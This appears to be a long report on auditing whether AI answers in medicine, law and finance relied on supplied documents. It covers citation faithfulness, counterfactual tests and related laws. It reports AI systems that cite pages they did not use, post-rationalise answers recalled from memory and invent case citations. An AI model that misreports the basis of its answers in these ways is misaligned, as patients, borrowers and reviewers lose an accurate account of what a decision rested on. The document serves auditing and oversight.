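# Auditing whether AI answers relied on the documents supplied to them, in medicine, law and finance

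## What it means for an answer to rest on supplied documents

Auditing an AI answer for document reliance means finding out whether the answer came from the documents supplied to the system or from what the system learned in training. The question comes up mostly in medicine, law and finance, because decisions there often have to rest on a particular, current text, such as a patient's record, a statute in force or a borrower's file. An AI system can give the right answer and cite that text without having used it, and a reader can't tell this from the answer alone.

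The AI systems in this report are language models, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes the probability of every possible next token, given the text so far.

### Memory and supplied documents

A fact in a model's answer can come from the model's memory or from the text it receives with the question. Memory, which researchers call parametric knowledge, is the factual knowledge stored in the model's weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training on a very large body of text. The text received with the question is called the supplied documents, or context.

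Language models recall facts about well-known subjects more reliably than facts about obscure ones. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) tested ten models on 14,000 factual questions without giving them any documents. GPT-3, the best performer, answered 35% of all the questions correctly but only 19% of the 4,000 about the most obscure subjects. Adding a paragraph from Wikipedia helped most with obscure subjects, but it could make a large model less accurate on famous ones because the paragraph was sometimes misleading. Those models are old and the scores would be higher today. The pattern still matters for an auditor because a model is more likely to have needed no document for a well-known fact, such as a standard drug dose or a leading statute, than for an obscure one.

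What a model learned in training can also be out of date. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) collected 512 medical questions on which systematic reviews, which pool the evidence on a question, had changed their verdict over the years. Eight models answered them without documents, and between 32% and 41% of the answers matched the outdated verdict. Random guessing would match it about a third of the time, because there were only three verdicts to choose from. Two other findings in the paper are stronger evidence of outdated knowledge. On a larger set of 16,501 questions, models did worse on recent questions than on older ones. And in the open training data of one model, OLMo 2, older reviews turned up more often than newer ones, presumably because they have had longer to spread across the web.

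The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program searches a document collection and gives the model what it finds. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) describe one such pipeline in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. They cut Wikipedia into chunks of 100 tokens, put the article's title at the head of each chunk, and indexed the chunks. For each question, a keyword method picked 30 chunks, a finer ranking model reordered them, and the best five went to the language model with the question. The model, Cohere's Command R+, then predicted which chunks were relevant, predicted which ones to cite, wrote an answer without citations, and finally wrote one with them. In a hospital, the collection would hold guidelines and patient notes instead. A user can also skip the search and paste in a file, which raises the same question of whether the answer relied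 on the supplied text.

### Where the citation comes from

Some systems write an answer first, then search for passages that match it and cite those. Wallat and colleagues count such citations as unfaithful by design, because the search for sources starts only after the answer is written. This holds even if the model already had documents when it wrote the answer, as long as the citations come from a separate, later search.

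Other systems have the model write the citation along with the answer. The model predicts the marker "[1]" just as it predicts the rest of the text. The marker may reflect where the answer came from, but the design doesn't guarantee it.

In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) studied what triggers a citation marker in one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They ran each question twice, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. Then they copied internal signals from one run into the other and measured whether this made the model more likely to open a citation bracket or to write a full stop. A large part of the effect came simply from the same name, such as "Uganda", appearing in both the document and the question. The signal at the answer word itself was not among the most decisive, as one would expect it to be if the model cited a page because it found the answer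 there. They conclude that a citation can come from a shallow process running alongside the one that produces the answer. However, they tested one small model, mostly with a single document at a time, and did not trace how it produced the answer, so the claim that the two processes are separate is closer to a hypothesis than a result.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, call the citation marker "a promise about provenance" and show how a small edit can break that promise. A model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. When they pasted four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary instead.

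### Support and reliance

The word "grounded" tends to cover two different relations between an answer and its source. One is support, a relation between texts in which the cited passage states or implies the claim. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) reports a common test for support, taken from earlier work by Rashkin and colleagues. A statement passes if it is true with "According to P" in front of it, where P is the source. Depending on how strictly the test is applied, the statement must use the same words as the source, paraphrase it fairly, or only follow logically from it.

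A claim relies on a document if the model made the claim because of that document. Changing the relevant part of the document would therefore change the claim.

Worledge and colleagues distinguish two kinds of attribution. Corroborative attribution identifies sources that support a statement, regardless of which model wrote it. Contributive attribution identifies sources that helped cause the model to write the statement. The paper defines contributive attribution for training data, by what the model would have written if it had never been trained on a given source. An appendix extends the definition to supplied text, by what the model would have written if the source had been missing from the prompt. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) applies contributive attribution to supplied text.

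A good citation should deliver both support and reliance. Wallat and colleagues build this into their definition. A citation of a document for a statement is faithful if:

1. the document was among those that the model received;
2. the document supports the statement;
3. the document causally affected the statement.

Post-rationalisation means that a model produces an answer from memory and then finds a passage to go with it. The passage may well support the answer. An experiment in the paper that uses this term suggests that post-rationalisation is common.

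The causal condition is the difficult one because the output does not show whether it is met, so they propose testable consequences. If an experimenter alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should either give a different statement or reach the same one by another route, such as other evidence or its memory. Adding irrelevant documents should not change the citation. Because the model can take another route, an unchanged answer after the edit does not show whether it originally relied on the document. The model may have ignored the document both times, or it may have used the document the first time and fallen back on memory the second.

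### A drug dose after the guideline changed

In an invented case, a national guideline used to set the starting dose of a certain drug at 20 mg a day. Two years ago its committee lowered the dose to 10 mg, with 5 mg for patients with poor kidney function. A hospital runs a RAG assistant with the current guideline in its collection. The assistant's model finished training after the change, so its memory may hold the new dose, the old one, or both. A doctor asks for the starting dose for a patient with healthy kidneys.

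Changes like this are routine. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) compared successive editions of clinical guidelines and extracted 1,709 changed recommendations, 152 of them changes to dose or schedule.

Four things can happen when the doctor asks. The last column of the table covers a case where the committee later changes the standard dose to 15 mg but not the kidney dose, and the hospital loads the new edition but keeps the same model.

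| Case | How the answer came about | Answer now | Answer after the next revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relied and supported | The model took the standard dose from the page | 10 mg [1] | 15 mg [1] |
| Supported but recalled | The dose came from memory, and the model cited a page that agrees | 10 mg [1] | 10 mg [1] |
| Relied but misread | The model took the kidney dose from the page by mistake | 5 mg [1] | 5 mg [1] |
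| Neither | The old dose came from memory, and the model cited the page anyway | 20 mg [1] | 20 mg [1] |

An assistant that read the 10 mg dose in the guideline and one that recalled it from memory give the doctor the same answer, with the same bracketed citation. Comparing the answer with the guideline cannot tell them apart. The difference appears only when the guideline changes again, and by then a patient may have received the wrong dose.

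The misread answer is a different sort of failure. The model used the page, but the page does not give 5 mg for this patient, so anyone who checks it will reject the answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out that contributive attribution helps here because it leads to the passage the model misread, while a corroborative method might find nothing. The citation is still not faithful under the definition from Wallat and colleagues, which requires the passage to support the answer as well as the model to have relied on it.

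A real model can fit different rows of the table, depending on what the document says. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) asked models 249 questions about drug doses and altered the doses in the reference pages they supplied. One question asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, for agitated adults. The reference answer was 30 mg. GPT-4o answered 20 mg with no page, 30 with the unaltered page, and 45 when the page said 45. When the page said 3, 12 or 300 mg, the model answered 20 again. Across the study, models adopted the page's figure less often the further it was from the answer they gave without a page. That pattern does not fully explain the olanzapine answers, because GPT-4o adopted 45 but not 12, which is closer to 20.

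The wording of a document can also affect whether a model relies on it. In *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models*, Farahani and Johansson (2024) asked ATLAS, an early RAG model, for the capital of Sweden. ATLAS answered Milan when given the sentence "In 1634, Milan became the official capital of Sweden", but Stockholm when given "Milan has been the capital since 1634". So an auditor who finds that a system relied on its documents for one answer cannot assume that it did so for the next.

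### When memory and page agree

The olanzapine case was easy in one respect, because the model gave 20 mg from memory but answered 30 mg when it had the true page, which listed 30 mg. The page must have changed the answer. In the dose example, memory and the page may both give 10 mg, and then an answer of 10 mg doesn't show whether the model relied on the page.

A cause is necessary for an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it, and sufficient if it would have brought about the outcome on its own. Suppose two neighbours call the fire brigade about the same fire, and either call alone would have brought the engine. Each call was sufficient and neither was necessary, which philosophers call overdetermination. There may be no single answer to which call brought the engine, or there may be one that is hard to find. Perhaps the dispatcher acted on one call and never picked up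 the other. Even then, the engine would still have come without the call the dispatcher acted on.

A model can use a document even when it could have answered without it. Write *p*(*a* | *D*, *q*) for the probability that the model gives answer *a* to question *q* when supplied with document *D*. To test whether the document was necessary, an auditor asks the question again without it and compares *p*(*a* | *D*, *q*) with *p*(*a* | *q*). Suppose the probability of answering "10 mg" is 0.97 with the document and 0.93 without it. The model may still have copied the dose from the document in the first run and recalled it from memory in the second. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) raises this objection to methods that delete passages. When the evidence is redundant, the model can still produce the value from another passage or from memory, so the drop is small whichever source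 it originally used.

There is no clean way to run the companion test, which would remove the model's memory and keep the page. Anyone can delete a document from the input, but memory is stored in the weights, which the model also needs to process the page. The nearest substitute is to put a value on the page that memory is unlikely to supply. If the dose on the page is now 15 mg and the model answers 15, the page was enough to produce that answer without a remembered dose.

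Abbas and colleagues ran tests of this kind on several models. For Qwen2.5-7B, they looked at 220 claims that the model could also produce without any passages. In 191 of these, the answer still followed the altered passage. A model's ability to recall an answer is therefore poor evidence that it did so. However, altering the passage creates a conflict between memory and document that was absent from the original run, and the model may have behaved differently without that conflict.

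Saying that a claim relied on a document can mean that the claim came from the document, or that it would change if the document did. When the document agrees with what the model learned in training, there may be no clear answer to which of them the claim came from, since both can raise the probability of the same token at once. There is still a clear answer to whether a particular change to the document would change the claim, and this is what a hospital most needs to know before the next revision comes out.

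### Does recall matter if the answer is right?

Whether an answer rests on the supplied documents matters even when the answer is correct, mainly because a recalled answer agrees with the documents only by coincidence, and that agreement can end without notice. For example, if a legislature amends a statute and a law firm loads the new text, the assistant can keep giving the old time limit while citing the new text, even if all its earlier answers were correct.

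A recalled answer may also match one patient's documents but not another's. If the patient's notes record poor kidney function, the right dose is 5 mg. An assistant that recalls the standard dose will be right about most patients and will score highly on a test made up of typical ones, but it will be wrong about patients whose files differ from the norm.

For some decisions, the basis matters in itself. Suppose a bank turns down a borrower because an AI assistant gave the usual answer for people in her occupation, without using anything in her file. She has a fair complaint even if the file would have justified a refusal, and in some settings the decision-maker is legally required to decide on the file.

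The contrary view is that an answer only needs to be true and supported. Worledge and colleagues come close to this view when they discuss fact-checking. They say one corroborating source is enough to take a statement as true if the sources are current, trustworthy and consistent with each other. How the model arrived at the statement doesn't matter. People often work this way. A consultant who knows a dose by heart may look it up to be safe, and the page she finds is good evidence to show a colleague even though she didn't get the number from it. Checking also catches a remembered dose that is out of date. If the guideline changes from 10 mg to 15 mg, a pharmacist who opens it will see that it no longer supports 10 mg.

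This is a strong argument, but it only works if someone opens the page for every answer, including the thousandth in a row that looks fine. Even then, the person checking can confirm the sentence on the screen and miss what the model left out. Zeng and colleagues gave 14 models the new guidance and asked for the updated recommendation. The strongest, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised the change in 98.0% of cases but incorporated it fully in only 77.9%. The prompts also contained the old recommendation, so the shortfall need not come from the model's memory. In the smaller model they studied most closely, common faults included a missing qualifier and the wrong group of patients. If the guideline allows 10 mg only for patients under 70, an answer of "10 mg [1]" can pass a quick check against the page and still be wrong for a patient aged 75.

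## What the law asks for in medicine, law and finance

Existing rules set three kinds of requirements for answers and decisions that involve AI. Some require cited sources to exist and to support the statement. Others require that a person be able to review the basis of a recommendation. A smaller group requires the decision to have been based on particular evidence, such as a patient's record or the contents of a credit file, and only this group concerns reliance. Lawmakers wrote most of these rules for other software, or without software in mind, so how they apply to an assistant that searches and cites documents is partly a matter of interpretation.

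### Sources that support the answer

Lawyers' duties mostly concern whether their claims are supported. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who files a document certifies, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that its legal arguments are "warranted by existing law" or by a serious argument for changing that law. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) applies lawyers' general duties of competence and candour to generative AI. Lawyers must check the tool's output, and how thoroughly depends on the tool and the task. The opinion is advisory, but courts have enforced the underlying duties under existing rules.

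In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited decisions ChatGPT had invented. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeal court found that 21 of the 23 case quotations in an opening brief were fabricated, and ordered the lawyer to pay $10,000. The court wrote that no filing should contain a citation that the responsible lawyer has not "personally read and verified". A public database kept by Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, held more than 500 rulings dealing with AI-invented material by the end of 2025. Many involved people representing themselves, and some ended in a warning, so the total is not a count of sanctioned lawyers.

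A lawyer can meet these duties without knowing where the AI answer came from. If an assistant recalls a leading case from training and links to it, the lawyer complies by reading the case and finding that it supports the argument. Judges test a legal argument against the law as it stands, however the lawyer found it. Reading the case is essential because even research tools that search real case law sometimes misstate it.

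US rule-makers have proposed a stricter standard for AI output offered as evidence. Under proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707, a court could admit machine-generated evidence without an expert witness only if it met the Rule 702 standard for expert testimony. That standard includes resting on "sufficient facts or data" and applying a reliable method reliably to the facts of the case. The output of simple scientific instruments would be exempt. Public comment closed on 16 February 2026. The proposal is not law, and on the normal timetable it could not take effect before December 2027. If it did, an opposing party could question whether the output was based on the facts of the case at all, which is closer to a question about reliance than anything in Rule 11.

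### A basis that a person can review

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software for diagnosis and treatment as a medical device, but Congress has exempted some software that supports clinicians' decisions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which the agency issued on 29 January to replace a version from 6 January, explains how it reads the exemption. The software must meet four criteria in the statute:

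1. It does not process medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart trace.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, which can include clinical guidelines as well as the patient's details.
3. It supports a health professional's decision or gives the professional recommendations.
4. It enables the professional "to independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

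Software that fails a criterion is still legal, but it remains a device, so FDA's device rules can apply. The guidance is not binding, although the criteria are.

For the fourth criterion, FDA recommends that makers name the intended users and patients, list the inputs the software needs, and describe in plain language how they developed and validated it. The output should also show gaps, such as missing or corrupted data. Clinicians should be able to identify the sources, for example a guideline with its date or version, and see how the software matched the patient's details to the guideline's criteria.

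The FDA does not think software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can meet this criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review anything. It also cites automation bias, people's tendency to over-rely on automated suggestions. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that the agency has still not explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

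The hospital assistant in the drug-dose example could probably meet the fourth criterion whether its model read the dose or recalled it, because the doctor can check the dose against the cited guideline in a minute. But FDA also wants makers to identify "the inputs used to generate the recommendations", which assumes that they can tell which inputs were used. In a conventional program, a programmer wrote the rule that turns kidney function into a dose, so the inputs are known from the code. A language model can receive the guideline and not use it, and FDA does not ask the maker to show that the model used it. Covington lists AI among the subjects the guidance does not cover, although FDA mentions it in passing as one of the methods a maker might describe.

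The looser reading, under which a relevant page counts even if the model ignored it, seems more likely to prevail. The criterion is meant to let clinicians use their own judgement, and a current, relevant page helps them do that however the model reached its answer. A stricter reading is possible because the statute refers to *the* basis of the recommendation. On that reading, a doctor who reviews a page the model ignored has not reviewed the basis.

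The California Assembly's *AB 1979 Assembly Third Reading* (2026) describes a bill, as amended in April 2026, that would bar clinics and hospitals from making certain clinical decisions solely on the output of a decision-support system. A licensed professional would have to exercise independent judgement before approving such a decision. This requirement too concerns the human reviewer, so a decision could be lawful even if the model had cited a page it did not use.

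The European Union's AI Act will require something similar of systems it classes as high-risk. Article 13 requires them to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output, and Article 14 requires them to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

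### Decisions that rest on the patient's record

California's rule for health insurers goes further. The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024), in force since January 2025, covers software used in utilization review, the process in which an insurer decides whether the care a doctor has requested is medically necessary. The insurer must ensure that the tool "bases its determination on" the following, as applicable:

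- the patient's medical or other clinical history;
- the individual circumstances that the requesting doctor or other provider presents;
- other relevant information in the patient's clinical record.

The tool must not base its determination "solely on a group dataset", and it must not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed professional can do that, after "reviewing and considering" the provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. In practice, the tool can approve a request or prepare the case for a person to review.

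The words "bases its determination on" describe a cause. Suppose a tool approves 14 days of rehabilitation because patients with that fracture usually get 14, then cites a physiotherapist's note that happens to recommend 14. The note supports the approval but did not cause it. On a natural reading, the insurer has broken the rule even though the patient got the right care.

The statute bans the use of group data only when a tool uses nothing else, so a tool that combines group data with the patient's record can comply. The statute also does not define "group dataset". A language model's memory comes from text about very many people and cases, but it is unclear whether a regulator would count that memory as a group dataset.

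The Act lets state regulators inspect these tools and makes it a crime for a health plan to wilfully break the Act's rules. The California Department of Insurance's *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025) repeats the list of what a tool must base its decision on, then devotes much of its space to discrimination. Neither text explains how an inspector would establish what a decision was based on. The Act also requires a denial letter to give the clinical reasons and the criteria used, which an inspector could compare with the record to check whether it supports the denial.

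Other states have since passed their own laws. Maryland's HB 820 (2025) uses almost the same words as California's law. Texas's SB 815 (2025) forbids reviewers from using an automated system to make an adverse decision, wholly or partly. Arizona's HB 2175 (2025) requires a medical director to review each denial individually, and Nebraska's LB 77 (2025) bars AI from being the sole basis of a denial. The Texas and Arizona laws mainly regulate who makes the decision, which is easier to verify than what the decision was based on.

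Federal rules require private insurers that provide Medicare, the public programme mainly for people over 65, to base decisions about medical necessity on information including the patient's medical history, physicians' recommendations and clinical notes. In February 2024 the agency that runs Medicare told these insurers that an algorithm would not comply if it based coverage decisions on a larger dataset instead of the patient's own history.

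### The dispute over nH Predict

The best-known lawsuit in this area began as a dispute about whether an insurer's decisions rested on patients' records. It concerns nH Predict, a prediction tool rather than a language model, which UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth uses for patients recovering in skilled nursing facilities. The tool compares a patient with similar past patients and estimates, among other things, how long the stay will last. Its database covers about six million patients, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* by Potter (2026), a critic of the insurance industry. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle in 2022, at age 91. The insurer paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

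The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used the tool in place of doctors, regardless of what the patient's own physician recommended. UnitedHealth Group replies in its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) that only physicians deny coverage, after an individual review and "without relying on nH Predict". It says that staff such as nurses and physical therapists use the tool to plan for discharge and to help decide when to review a stay, and that these staff can approve care but must refer possible denials to a physician.

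The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides state law on how insurers make coverage decisions. The two contract claims survived because UnitedHealth's plan documents told customers that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" make the decisions, and a court can compare that promise with what happened without applying Medicare's own standards.

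So the case now depends on who made the decisions. Knowing that doesn't establish what the decisions were based on, because a physician can sign a denial without opening the patient's record. Potter reports that plaintiffs in a separate suit against Cigna allege that doctors denied claims in batches, at about one a second. If so, doctors formally made each decision but can hardly have relied much on the patients' records.

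The most quoted number in the UnitedHealth case is weak evidence, though people have repeated it as the tool's error rate. The plaintiffs allege that more than 90% of denials were reversed on appeal, but Potter notes that, according to the complaint, only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Those with strong cases were probably more likely to appeal, and a wrong denial may not have come from the tool. A target in naviHealth's internal documents is more direct evidence of reliance. Potter writes that for 2023 the company wanted stays to come within 1% of the tool's projected days, and staff who missed the target risked discipline. Stays could match the projections just because the tool predicted well, but the risk of discipline also gave staff a reason to make them match.

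The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (9 March 2026) gave the plaintiffs part of what they would need to show this. UnitedHealth must hand over documents on how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions, along with records from the company's internal AI Review Board. UnitedHealth does not have to produce the tool's data, rules, source code or underlying medical guidelines, which the magistrate judge did not consider relevant to the contract claims. Without these, an outside expert would struggle to rebuild the tool and test whether changing a patient's record changes the projection. The judge did not yet decide whether UnitedHealth used the tool to make coverage decisions.

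The latest ruling, on 1 September 2026, was procedural and did not address what the denials were based on. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026), the magistrate judge let UnitedHealth amend its answer and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts. The amendment, which the company requested in UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026), adds a defence under the filed rate doctrine, which generally stops courts from second-guessing prices filed with a regulator.

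### Reasons for refusing credit

US credit law required lenders to give their real reasons long before generative AI existed. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The official commentary says the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". It adds that the lender must disclose the actual reason, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant may not see how it relates to creditworthiness.

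The borrower whom a bank's assistant turned down because of her occupation might also have a short credit history, which would have justified a refusal. If the assistant cites the page showing that history when it drafts the letter, anyone who compares the letter with her file will find that the stated reason is true. But the letter is a post-rationalisation, and it breaks the rule because the credit history did not lead to the refusal.

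The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes Regulation B, applied it to AI in two circulars. In Circular 2022-03, the bureau told lenders that they must give specific reasons even when their algorithm is complex. In Circular 2023-03, it told them not to pick a reason from the sample form unless it was the real one. An agency can withdraw such guidance quickly, and the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents at once in May 2025. But the duty to describe the factors actually considered does not depend on the circulars, because it is in the regulation's commentary. The bureau's November 2025 proposal to amend Regulation B dealt with other matters, mainly discrimination.

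The Fair Credit Reporting Act, a neighbouring US law, requires an insurer to notify a customer when it takes an adverse action "based in whole or in part on" a credit report. In *Safeco v. Burr* (2007), the Supreme Court held that "based on" "indicates a but-for causal relationship", so the report must have been necessary for the result. One of the insurers, GEICO, had worked out what applicants would have been offered with a neutral credit score, and it sent notices only to those who would have received a better offer. The Court accepted this counterfactual test, which replaces the evidence with something neutral and checks whether the decision changes.

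If a model would have approved the same 14 days without the patient's record, the approval was not "based on" the record in the *Safeco* sense, even if the model read the record and took the number from it. On this reading, a tool could break California's rule whenever a patient is typical, which is an awkward result. *Safeco* concerned a different statute, however, and a California court could reasonably ask instead whether a different record would have changed the tool's decision. That question better suits the purpose of SB 1120, which is meant to protect patients whose circumstances differ from the average.

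### Explaining an automated decision in Europe

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment. The EU Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025 that the customer was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their personal data.

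The judges held that a company can't simply hand over a formula, which most people could not use, or refuse merely by calling the method a trade secret. A company that claims a trade secret must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. The judges also suggested that a company might explain how much different personal data would have changed the result. As in *Safeco*, this compares the actual decision with one made on altered facts.

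The word "actually" makes this ruling relevant to reliance, because a plausible account of how a lender might have reached its decision would not be enough if the system had worked differently. But the right covers only decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly significant effects. An earlier ruling, *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, 2023), widened this somewhat by treating a credit score as a decision when a lender draws strongly on it. The right does not apply when a doctor or loan officer uses an assistant and then makes a real decision.

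Article 86 of the AI Act covers some of those cases, including decisions in which a human took part. It gives people seriously affected by a high-risk system the right to an explanation of "the role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure" and of the main elements of the decision. Because the right applies only to high-risk systems, it can have little practical effect until the postponed rules apply. Even then, an organisation could accurately describe the assistant's role ("it summarised the file for the loan officer") without establishing which parts of the file affected the summary.

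### Records and model-risk rules

Record-keeping rules determine which records an auditor can examine later. Regulation B requires lenders to keep a consumer's application for 25 months after notifying the applicant of the decision, along with other recorded information "used in evaluating the application". If a lender uses an AI assistant, this information should arguably include the passages the search program gave the model. A lender that keeps only the whole file and the final letter can't tell which pages the model received.

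US securities brokers must keep their business communications, generally for at least three years. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees them, reminded firms in 2024 that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. Its oversight report for 2026 suggests, but does not require, storing prompts and outputs and tracking which model version was used. These records would give an auditor much of what they need to rerun an old question.

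Banks also have guidance on model risk, the danger of loss from wrong or misused models. The 2011 version from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency called for documentation, independent validation and "effective challenge" by people able to criticise the model. In April 2026 the US banking agencies replaced it with guidance that does not cover generative AI. This kind of validation mostly tests whether a model performs well across many cases, which a model can do even if it ignored one borrower's file.

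Article 12 of the AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically. It lists in detail what the logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, where they must include the reference database and the input data that led to a match. For credit scoring or medical devices, the Act requires enough logging to trace risks and monitor the system, but does not specify that the logs must include the retrieved documents. Organisations using the systems must generally keep the logs for at least six months, which may be too short for a dispute over a loan or an injury.

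### Which rules a support check would satisfy

A support check only compares the answer with the cited source. The table shows how this check applies to the main rules and gives their status in December 2026.

| Rule | Status | Would a support check be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 11 and lawyers' duty to verify | In force | Largely, if the lawyer reads the source and confirms it is current law |
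| FDA's fourth criterion | Statute in force; guidance final but non-binding | Partly; the clinician also needs to see the inputs, their gaps and how the maker validated the software |
| California SB 1120 and Maryland HB 820 | In force | No; the determination must be based on the patient's own information |
| Regulation B | In force | No; the reasons must be the factors actually considered |
| GDPR, after *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* | In force | No; the explanation must describe the procedure actually applied |
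| AI Act, Articles 12, 13 and 86 | High-risk duties start December 2027 or August 2028 | No; they call for logs, transparency and an account of the system's role |
| Proposed Rule 707 | Not law | No; the court would also examine the method and how it was applied to the facts |

A decision can also meet a rule about its actual basis but fail a support check. If a bank's assistant misreads a monthly income of $6,000 as $600 and the bank refuses the loan, a letter giving "insufficient income" as the reason accurately describes the factor the bank considered. The letter complies with Regulation B's rule on reasons even though the file doesn't support the refusal, and the borrower can learn from it which mistake to challenge. A letter giving a different reason that the file did support would have hidden the mistake from her.

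## The view that a checked citation is enough

One view is that an auditor need only check that the cited source supports each claim in an answer. On this view, it makes no difference whether the model took the claim from the source or recalled it from training. Most tests of AI citations measure this kind of support, so the approach has well-developed methods and plenty of data.

### The case for checking support alone

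A doctor who asks for a starting dose wants to know whether the current guideline gives that dose for her patient. If she opens the cited page and finds it there, she can prescribe, and learning that the model had also memorised the number would not change her decision. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, a study of physicians in the United States and the Netherlands, some doctors described checking the references behind an answer. One used the search assistant Perplexity because it shows its sources.

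Human professionals mostly face the same test. A consultant may recognise a disease at a glance and work out her reasons afterwards, and her colleagues will judge those reasons. The test can also find errors in what people write. In *Med-V1*, Jin, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran an automatic support checker over about 57,000 statements from published clinical guidelines, each with a single citation. It flagged about 5% as contradicting the article they cited. Two reviewers checked 100 of the flagged statements and confirmed 32. They didn't need to know how the guideline committees had made the mistakes.

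The comparison with people is limited, because the law sometimes requires people to give their actual reasons too. Regulation B, for example, requires lenders to do so when they refuse credit.

Another argument for this view is that anyone who has an answer and its sources can check whether the sources support it, while AI companies rarely let outsiders rerun their systems on altered documents or look inside the model. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested commercial legal research tools by pasting questions into the ordinary chat windows and reading the cases the tools cited. Fewer people are allowed to see a patient's record or a borrower's file, but those who are can check an answer against it without access to the model.

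### How a support check works

The usual standard is "attributable to identified sources", which Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) defined in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. This is the "According to P" test described earlier. Trained annotators first judged whether a sentence was understandable, then whether the source supported it. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately left the quality of the source to other measures.

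Current checks follow the same idea in three steps. The checker splits the answer into claims, pairs each claim with the passages it cites, and tests whether the passages entail the claim. Entailment means that anyone who accepts the passages should also accept the claim.

Splitting an answer into separate claims matters because one sentence can hold several. *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the SourceCheckup study, gives the example of an answer that said 28.4% of men and 1.2% of women with a certain genetic make-up had disease related to iron overload. The program turned this into two claims, one for each sex, because a source might support only one of them. The checker also has to fill in missing context from the rest of the conversation, because nobody can check "he was 25 years old" without knowing who he was and when.

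Pairing statements with sources is hard because some systems put a footnote after each sentence and others list all their links at the end. The SourceCheckup preprint compared every statement with every source in the same answer and passed a statement if any source supported it. This is lenient, since a claim with the wrong footnote can pass if another source supports it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a stricter rule in *Verifiable by Construction*, counting a citation only for the claim just before it.

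A person can do the entailment test, and so can a classifier trained on pairs of texts or a general language model acting as judge. Model judges now agree with experts about as often as experts agree with each other. In the SourceCheckup preprint, GPT-4 matched the majority view of three doctors on 88% of 284 pairs, while pairs of doctors agreed with each other 85% of the time on average. Jin and colleagues trained a model small enough to run cheaply on very large numbers of citations. It scored about 73% on a set of 14,274 biomedical claims, roughly level with GPT-5. That score probably understates how good the model is, because two reviewers who examined 200 of its apparent errors attributed about 70% of them to a disputable answer key or a badly worded claim.

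Much of the remaining disagreement is about partial support and inference. *GenProve* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked models to link each sentence they wrote to its evidence and label the link as quotation, compression or inference. Models did well with quotation and much worse with inference. Inference is common in finance. If a borrower's file shows a monthly income of $6,000 and debt payments of $2,400, an assistant may write that debt takes up 40% of her income. That figure isn't in the file, so the checker has to do the arithmetic.

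### Citation recall and precision

Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) automated the human test in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, which introduced a benchmark called ALCE. ALCE scores citation recall, the share of statements that their citations fully support, and citation precision, the share of citations that help to support a statement.

Write *C* for the set of passages that a statement *s* cites. Recall for *s* is 1 if *C* contains at least one passage and the passages in *C*, read together, entail *s*. Otherwise it is 0. A citation *c* is irrelevant if both of these are true:

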